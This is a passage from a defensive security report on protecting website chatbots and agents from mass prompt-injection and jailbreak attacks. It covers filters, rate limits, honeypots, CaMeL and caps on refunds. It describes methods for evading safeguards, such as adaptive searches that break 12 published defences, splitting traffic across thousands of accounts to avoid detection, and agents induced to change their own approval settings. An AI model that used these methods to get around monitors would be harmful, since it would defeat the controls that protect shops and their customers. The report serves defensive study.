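The models and attacks in these results are now out of date, and the test favoured the defence in several ways. The researchers had fixed the altered strategies in advance, whereas a real attacker would probe the new filter and adjust. The harmless questions used for training and for measuring refusals came from the same collection, which probably made wrongful refusals look rarer than they would be elsewhere. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak soon after it happened. The monitor in *Breaking the Assumptions* suggests that this may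 be the hardest part.

Fixing one area may also leave others vulnerable. The universal biology jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.5's predecessor no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but Timm and colleagues found about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more, in each of the other four domains.

Peng and colleagues recommend rapid response mainly for cases where a single failure does little harm, because the provider can react only after it has seen an attack succeed. It is therefore better suited to stopping small frauds against many shops than to stopping requests for weapon recipes.

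### Limits on accounts and traffic divided between them

Rate limits cap how many messages an account can send in a given period. They give the other defences more time to work, because an attack that would take an hour without limits may take days. In the hypothetical case from the discussion of mass attacks, the attacker had to reach about 33,300 targets to break even. With a limit of 100 messages per account per day, that would take one account 333 days, or 333 accounts one day.

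Identity checks, such as requiring a phone number or payment card that no other account has used, make those accounts more expensive. If each account costs the attacker $5 and lasts for 100 messages, every message costs five cents more, and the break-even point rises from 33,300 targets to 50,000.

However, these limits apply only to people who need an account. A visitor who types into a shop's chat window uses the shop's account with the provider. An attacker who visits 20,000 shops once each stays within any limit a shop could reasonably set. Only a company that sees chats from many of the shops, such as the provider or the plugin's vendor, can notice that the same text or internet address keeps appearing.

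A provider can also compare accounts with each other. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes what such comparisons caught, although the case concerns model copying, not prompt attacks. Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The accounts allegedly generated more than 16 million exchanges, roughly 670 each.

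Many of the requests looked harmless on their own, but the campaigns stood out because variations of one request arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts through their IP addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Some accounts shared payment methods and were active at coordinated times.

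The operators had divided their traffic to prevent this. They bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts and spread requests across Anthropic's own service and the cloud companies that also offer Claude. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

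The disclosure is good evidence that a provider can link accounts in a large campaign, but it doesn't include how many campaigns went unnoticed or how many honest customers lost their accounts. It also gives only Anthropic's side. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three accused companies had responded publicly when it was published.

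Detection also came only after many exchanges. MiniMax's campaign reached more than 13 million, although Anthropic noticed it while it was still running. Even the smallest campaign had over 150,000 exchanges, more than four times the size of a prompt attack that breaks even after 33,300 messages. A prompt attack of the same size might be easier to recognise, since its messages would look stranger than ordinary requests for data analysis.

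Searching for an attack can leave more evidence than using it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that an automated attack on classifiers took about 660,000 queries and raised so many flags that monitoring requests in batches may detect it. Such a search would be conspicuous from a single account, but if it were spread over 24,000 accounts, each account would send fewer than 28 queries, and only comparing accounts would reveal the search.

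After its investigation, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes the fraudulent accounts had used most. Honest students, researchers and small companies now have to pass the same checks.

### Warnings from other providers and from decoys

If providers share what they find, an attacker gains less by spreading messages across them. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry organisation. Both accounts are about model copying, so they show that rivals are willing to cooperate against a common threat, but not that they share information about prompt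 attacks.

Peng and colleagues' method would make such exchanges more useful, because the recipient could build a filter from a single example. But a shared attack text still works against any provider that has not yet blocked it, so the companies have to limit who receives it. If they all train their filters on the same examples, the filters may also end up with the same gaps.

Defenders can also collect attacks with honeypots, which are decoy servers that have no real users. Elzer and colleagues built one that imitates an Ollama server without running a model. They ran four copies on the internet from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two with a cloud company and two at a university. In those 84 days, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

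About 79% of the requests were only for the server's list of models or its software version. Roughly 56,000 others were prompts to the supposed model, mostly trivial tasks such as multiplying two numbers or repeating a word, probably to check that it worked. There were 4,148 requests for information about the model or the system around it, some of them attempts at manipulation, but they used only 72 different wordings. Just 19 requests were for plainly harmful content, such as instructions for making drugs.

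The requests were highly repetitive even where their texts differed. In one group of 1,536 requests, the sender asked the model to reverse a random string of letters. The string kept changing, so the group contained 1,531 different texts, and a filter for exact copies would have missed nearly all of them. A simple pattern that ignores the random part would have caught the whole group.

About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, and 8% contacted all of them. This pattern could have come from many small operations or from a few larger ones that divided their traffic. In either case, a list of suspicious addresses from one decoy would miss those that contacted only the others. Some visitors were legitimate research scanners, so the number of addresses is not a count of attackers.

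The decoys had no model behind them, so the study shows what strangers tried but not what would have worked. It also recorded no indirect injections, which an attacker would plant in content for a system to read rather than send to an open server. Defenders would need decoy shops with a chat window to learn about attacks on shop chatbots. Mass attackers would struggle to avoid these decoys because checking each shop first would take more effort than sending the attack text.

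### Deliberate differences between deployments

Operators can also make repetition less effective by using different system prompts, filters or models across deployments, so that a prompt developed to attack one chatbot fails on the next. An attacker then needs more distinct attacks to compromise many deployments. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from comparisons of models and filters rather than from attacks on real deployments that were given different defences.

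A new system prompt is the easiest change to make, but it may achieve little. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences that add or rearrange instructions, and found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeeded with and without them. Two differently worded prompts may therefore have much the same weaknesses.

Combining different kinds of filter is more promising. When Cunningham and colleagues compared which attacks their filters missed, the probe inside the model and a separate classifier disagreed more often than two separate classifiers did, even though all of them had much the same training examples. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers. An operator who wants a second filter should therefore look for one that works differently, since another of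 the same type may have the same gaps.

Using different filters at different shops lets more everyday attacks through if some filters are worse than others. Suppose 1,000 shops use a filter that misses 5% of everyday attacks, and half of them switch to another that misses 20%. A text that gets past only the first filter now reaches 500 shops instead of 1,000, but the average share of everyday attacks that get through rises from 5% to 12.5%. If half of the texts that get past the first filter also get past the second, such a text reaches 750 shops on average, so the benefit is smaller. Running both filters at every shop avoids this trade-off but requires more computing power and produces more false refusals.

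The same trade-off is sharper for models, given the large differences in robustness that Timm and colleagues found. A business that switches from a robust model to a weak one to be different has probably made itself easier to attack. It also has to retest its chatbot on the new model and maintain it there. Different models can also share weaknesses. Some techniques in the leaderboard's collection worked on many models, though others depended on the model. Distillation from a common teacher adds to this overlap.

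Deliberately varying defences is therefore most useful when they are similarly strong. A provider may find this easier to do than thousands of shops would, for example by rotating different types of filter among its customers.

### Twelve defences that failed

Many defences that look strong fail against attackers who know how they work. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and none of the four types of defence withstood them.

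- **Instructions in the prompt.** Attacks from an existing test collection succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of these defences, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- **Training against known attacks.** For one model, the rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%.
- **Separate filters.** The search got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.
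- **Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about.** One such defence failed 76% of the time against a search that had no information about it and 95% of the time against one that did.

The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On selected tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

This is a serious objection to any defence supported only by a low success rate for old attacks. It applies to the results of Peng and colleagues. It applies less to those of Miah and colleagues, who included two attack programs absent from the training data but none designed to defeat TRACE. It also applies less to the classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues, because people attacked those directly for hundreds of hours.

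But Nasr and colleagues asked only whether each defence could be broken, and say they did not study how hard that was. They gave the attacker ample computing power. When attacking a filter, the search program received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a visitor to a shop's website would not see. The defences also stayed the same throughout, whereas a provider could close the attacker's accounts or retrain a filter on the first successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful, though limited, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

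### The useful life of an attack

A mass attacker needs a text to keep working long enough to recover the cost of finding it. In the invented case, the search cost $5,000 and each target brought in 15 cents after delivery costs. If rate limits hold the attacker to 1,000 targets an hour, the attack earns $150 an hour and breaks even after about 33 hours. If the provider blocks the text before then, the attacker loses money, even though the defence failed completely until the block.

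The attacker can then look for a replacement. The table shows the profit from one round, in which the attacker finds a text and uses it until the provider blocks it. In the last column, a small change to the old text is enough to get past the new filter.

| Time until the block | Replacement costs $5,000 | Replacement costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | loss of $4,100 | profit of $400 |
| 24 hours | loss of $1,400 | profit of $3,100 |
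| 72 hours | profit of $5,800 | profit of $10,300 |

A fast block is not enough if the attacker can evade it cheaply. If replacing a blocked text costs $500, the attacker still makes a small profit in every round, even when the provider reacts within six hours. A provider that takes a full day but blocks the whole family of related texts does better, because the attacker has to start the search again. This is the best argument for training filters on imitations of the observed text as well as the text itself.

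The times in the table are assumptions. Peng and colleagues measured how well a filter works once it has an example, not how long a provider takes to find the example, train the filter and check that it doesn't refuse too many ordinary questions.

An attacker who expects to be blocked quickly has reason to send everything at once, which rate limits prevent. Sending slowly avoids the limits and any alarm that depends on sudden traffic, but at 100 targets an hour, the attacker needs two weeks to recover the $5,000 spent on the search. If defenders notice a fixed share of attempts, such as one in 1,000, the attacker can expect to reach about 1,000 targets before the first discovery at any speed, and a slower attack gives defenders more time to respond before it becomes profitable.

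## Limiting what a deceived chatbot can do

A filter that blocks an attack text after 1,000 attempts cannot undo what the chatbots did during those attempts. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore advises organisations to plan for attacks that succeed. He compares a language model to a confused deputy, the security term for a program that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers models "inherently confusable". He thinks organisations can reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection but may never remove it, so they should rely mainly on ordinary code that restricts what the system can do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

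### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) lists three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Developers easily overlook the last property, because even loading an image or displaying a link can leak data through the web address. Vendors have usually fixed reported attacks by blocking this outbound communication, which leaves the model as easy to deceive as before.

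Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", distrusts products advertised as catching 95% of attacks. Such a product would let through 500 of the 10,000 attempts in a mass attack.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
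- it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule is broader than the trifecta because it also covers attacks that move money or delete files without stealing data.

A shop chatbot that reads customer reviews, sees orders and issues refunds has all three of the properties Meta lists. The shop can remove any one of them, but each removal has a drawback.

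| Property removed | What the shop changes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | The chatbot reads only text from staff | Answers based on reviews, and any conversation with strangers |
| Sensitive systems and data | The chatbot has no access to orders or payments | Order tracking and refunds |
| Changes and outside communication | The chatbot prepares refunds, and staff release them | Immediate refunds |

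The first option is hardly possible for a public chatbot, because any visitor can type an attack even if the chatbot reads no reviews. The shop could instead answer product questions in one session, which reads reviews but has no access to orders, and handle orders in another, which never reads reviews. This keeps a planted review away from the session with the refund tool, though the visitor's own messages still reach that session.

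David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. In the order session, the shop's software would show the chatbot only the signed-in customer's orders and accept only refunds that the customer could claim anyway. A deceived chatbot could still grant such a refund too generously, but it could not open anyone else's account.

### Separating the plan from untrusted text

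Some tasks need an agent that both reads untrusted text and acts. Willison proposed the dual-model pattern for these tasks in 2023. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by a label, so it can pass them on without reading them.

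The pattern has a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025. If the quarantined model extracts an email address from a document, an attacker who controls the document can make it return the wrong address. The privileged model then carries out the correct plan and sends the mail to the attacker. DeepMind's system, CaMeL, adds a check on where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him of tomorrow's meeting:

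1. The privileged model reads only the request and writes a short program: fetch the last email, have the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and marks its text as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
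4. Before it sends anything, the interpreter applies the rule for the email tool. If the recipient is someone the user already trusts, the message goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

Suppose the email also contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox. The program has no step for forwarding mail, and the model that reads the instruction cannot add one. It can at most return a false address, which the rule in the last step is meant to catch.

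*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's threat model, which assumes that the user is honest. That suits a personal assistant, whose user is the likely victim. In a shop's chatbot, the user may be the attacker, and the privileged model would treat the attacker's text as a trusted request. CaMeL would therefore protect the refund tool from instructions planted in a review, but the shop would need separate rules to guard against its visitors.

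### Security and task completion in tests

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent passes work to specialised agents. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, 12.9% succeeded on average, and when every agent used CaMeL, 0.2% did. The rate without CaMeL was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5. The set of attacks was fixed, so the zero does not show that GPT-5.5 would resist an attacker who adapts.

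The remaining successful attacks all exploited one gap between agents. In a demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent kept the database text out of its planning but put the summary into its message to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and also emailed the data to an outsider. A shop would have the same gap if its chatbot passed refund requests to a separate payment agent.

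Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any system of this kind with more than one agent and a source of untrusted text is open to such an attack for some request. Their remedy gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. None of the 949 attacks succeeded against it, but that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, or 4,000 in a million attempts, so the design itself is the stronger evidence. The tests also left out CaMeL's rules on where data may go, so they don't measure how well CaMeL stops a false address.

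This protection makes agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The extra channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. One reason is that the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data, so developers have to describe in advance what every tool returns.

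Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its data rules on 97 harmless tasks, using a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49. In 22 others the plan did not do what the user wanted, and in at least 17 the rules blocked the task. They did not run the same tasks without CaMeL, so it is unclear how many of the failures it caused.

The researchers' own addition, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before the first step. CaMeL's rules apply to one action at a time, so they cannot easily require that a refund come after an inspection of the returned goods. In a test with seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent, CaMeLoT caught all of them and a simplified CaMeL caught one. However, the researchers had chosen most of the plans to be ones that CaMeL could not catch.

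Evidence from adaptive attacks also favours restricting actions over recognising attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite injections, showing it only which earlier ones had worked. The filter PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded against it. Five defences had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on that agent, and only Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls, also withstood the rewritten ones. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked, without naming an action. Separating the agent's plan from untrusted text helps little with such requests, because the user wants the plan to come from that text.

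Hardly anyone uses these designs yet. An employee of the security company Sophos reported in SC Media in 2026 that no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent, had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that companies that want firm guarantees face a technical obstacle, because CaMeL writes its plans in a form of Python, whose flexibility makes programs hard to verify in advance.

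### Approval and short-lived credentials

Human approval works only if the right person gives it. The owner of an email assistant can refuse to send a suspicious message, but a shop gains nothing by asking a visitor to confirm a refund that the visitor is trying to steal, so its staff have to decide. If each decision takes 30 seconds, 10,000 requests take 83 hours of staff time, so approval slows a mass attack but also delays honest customers.

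People who face many such requests start to approve them without reading, which Meta names as a way its own rule can fail. Some attacks avoid the request altogether. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes coding agents that an attacker could induce to change their own approval settings. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends reserving approval for consequential steps and showing reviewers the exact effect and destination of an action. A request to refund $20 to a card that did not pay for the order is easier to judge than a request to use the payment tool.

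Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, determine what a deceived agent can reach. OpenAI advises companies to issue a narrow credential for each task and have it expire soon. The shop could issue a key that allows one refund on one order within five minutes. An attacker who obtains this key can do far less with it than with a permanent key to the payment system. Stopping the agent does not cancel a key it has already passed on, so the shop has to revoke the key separately.

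The key should also stay outside the model's input. A separate program can add it when the agent calls a tool, so the model has no secret to reveal. But SC Media notes that an agent that writes its own web requests can address one to the attacker's server, and the program will attach the key. A safer tool sends requests only to a fixed address and lets the model fill in only a few fields, such as the order number and the amount.

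### Caps on one conversation and on the total

A spending cap limits the loss no matter what the model does, provided the payment system enforces it. If the cap is only written into the system prompt, an attacker can override it like any other instruction. OpenAI recommends placing such limits as close as possible to the action they restrict.

A cap per conversation limits the loss from a single misuse but not the total loss from a mass attack. If a chatbot can refund at most $20 per conversation, 10,000 conversations can still cost the shop $200,000. Each refund is within the limit and, checked separately, would pass CaMeL's rules or a check of the whole plan. According to Chu, attacks on agents in general can cause harm through a combination of actions that are all authorised.

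The shop therefore also needs a cap on total daily refunds. If it normally refunds $500 a day and sets the cap at $1,000, an attacker using the same 10,000 conversations can take no more than $1,000 on the first day. The attacker in the earlier invented case spent $5,000 finding the text, and would have to steal from this shop for at least five days without being stopped to recover that money from it alone.

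The software has to keep an accurate refund total while many conversations run at once. Suppose refunds have reached $980 and the software checks the total for 500 conversations at the same moment. It finds room for another $20 each time and approves all 500 refunds, which raises the total to $10,980. To prevent this, the payment system has to check the limit and reserve the money in a single step.

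Even a correctly set cap on total refunds protects only the shop that sets it. An attacker who takes one $20 refund from each of 10,000 shops still collects $200,000, while each shop loses only $20. Only a company that handles refunds for many of the shops, such as the plugin's vendor or a payment processor, could notice or limit the total.

### Automatic shutdown and its abuse

A shutdown rule stops an action when its total becomes abnormal, usually long before a daily cap is reached. Suppose a shop issues four refunds an hour on average, and its software suspends refunds at the fifteenth within one hour. At $20 each, the shop loses at most $300 before the suspension. If customers ask for refunds independently, chance alone would trigger the rule about once in six years. But refunds often come in clusters. If a faulty batch of goods triples the rate, the rule would suspend refunds in almost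 a quarter of the hours affected.

An attacker can also trigger the rule on purpose to deny refunds to honest customers. If the software counts requests, a dozen messages are enough, even if none of them deceives the model. Counting only completed refunds makes this harder. With an attack that works on 2% of attempts, as in the invented case, 11 extra refunds take about 550 attempts, which cost $27.50 at five cents each. That is still cheap for a competitor or a blackmailer. A higher threshold would make sabotage more expensive but would also let a thief take more before the suspension.

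The shop can reduce the damage by suspending as little as possible. The chatbot can keep answering product questions while refund requests wait for staff. OpenAI likewise recommends limiting automatic responses to small, pre-approved steps, having people decide unclear cases, and settling in advance what must happen before the service resumes. A plugin vendor has to be more careful, because a single switch for all its customers would let one attacker stop refunds on thousands of websites. It could suspend the tool for the affected shops first, and for everyone only if the pattern spreads.

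A patient thief can stay below the shutdown threshold. If honest requests are independent, five extra refunds an hour would go unnoticed on about four days in five and bring in $2,400 a day. A daily cap is therefore still needed alongside the shutdown rule.

### Attacks that need only two properties

Ariel Fogel told the Infosecurity Europe conference that research had shown attacks working with only two of the three properties. He calls the trifecta and the Rule of Two useful for limiting damage but not complete defences. Infosecurity Magazine's report of his talk doesn't identify a study, but such attacks are easy to construct. For example, a chatbot that reads reviews and issues refunds but sees no private data has only two parts of the trifecta, yet an attacker can use it to steal money. Under Meta's rule, the same chatbot has all three properties if the shop counts the payment system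 as sensitive, so the number depends on how the shop classifies its tools.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram as labelling any two properties "Safe", but in the text Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences, and excludes false information in an agent's answers. A biased product recommendation may do little harm to one user, but a planted text that biases the answers of thousands of assistants can do considerable damage, even when they all follow the rule.

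Fogel also warned that lists of permitted commands have sometimes made attacks easier, because the attacker needed only commands already on the list. Removing a property therefore limits an attack only to the extent that the remaining tools are harmless.

Stricter limits reduce what an agent can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) presents designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The Record reports that one proposal cited by David C would, by its author's own admission, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The SC Media article describes trial projects that failed because their agents could do too little. A shop may lose little, since it knows in advance the few things its chatbot has to do.

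### Who can apply each measure

OpenAI's guide divides the work between the company that runs an agent platform and the business that uses it. The platform company must protect the credentials it stores and keep its customers separate from one another, while the business decides which data the agent may access and when a person must approve its actions. For website chatbots, the measures divide roughly as follows.

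| Measure | Model developer | Plugin maker | Website owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer dangerous combinations | Warns customers about them | Ships risky tools switched off | Chooses which tools to switch on |
| Separate planning | Trains models that write reliable plans | Builds the separation into the software | Chooses a plugin that has it |
| Approval | Has no view of the shop's rules | Provides the approval step | Assigns staff to it |
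| Credentials | Protects access to the model | Keeps keys away from the model | Grants narrow access |
| Caps on refunds | Cannot see most payments | Enforces limits within and across shops | Sets the amounts |
| Shutdown | Can suspend a customer's access | Can suspend one tool everywhere | Can suspend refunds and use staff instead |

The plugin maker has the most influence over how much damage a mass attack can do, because its choices apply to every site that installs the software. Owners who keep the default system prompt may well keep the default limits too, so thousands of shops could end up with no daily cap on refunds if the plugin maker doesn't set one.

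If the vendor does nothing, a website owner can still leave the refund tool off or ask the payment company to limit refunds from the chatbot's account. But an owner who connects several tools to a chatbot without help also becomes responsible for checking that they are safe together. Willison warns that vendors cannot protect people who mix tools themselves, because each tool may be safe alone and the danger arises only when one gives the chatbot private data, another lets it read a stranger's text, and a third lets it send the data out.
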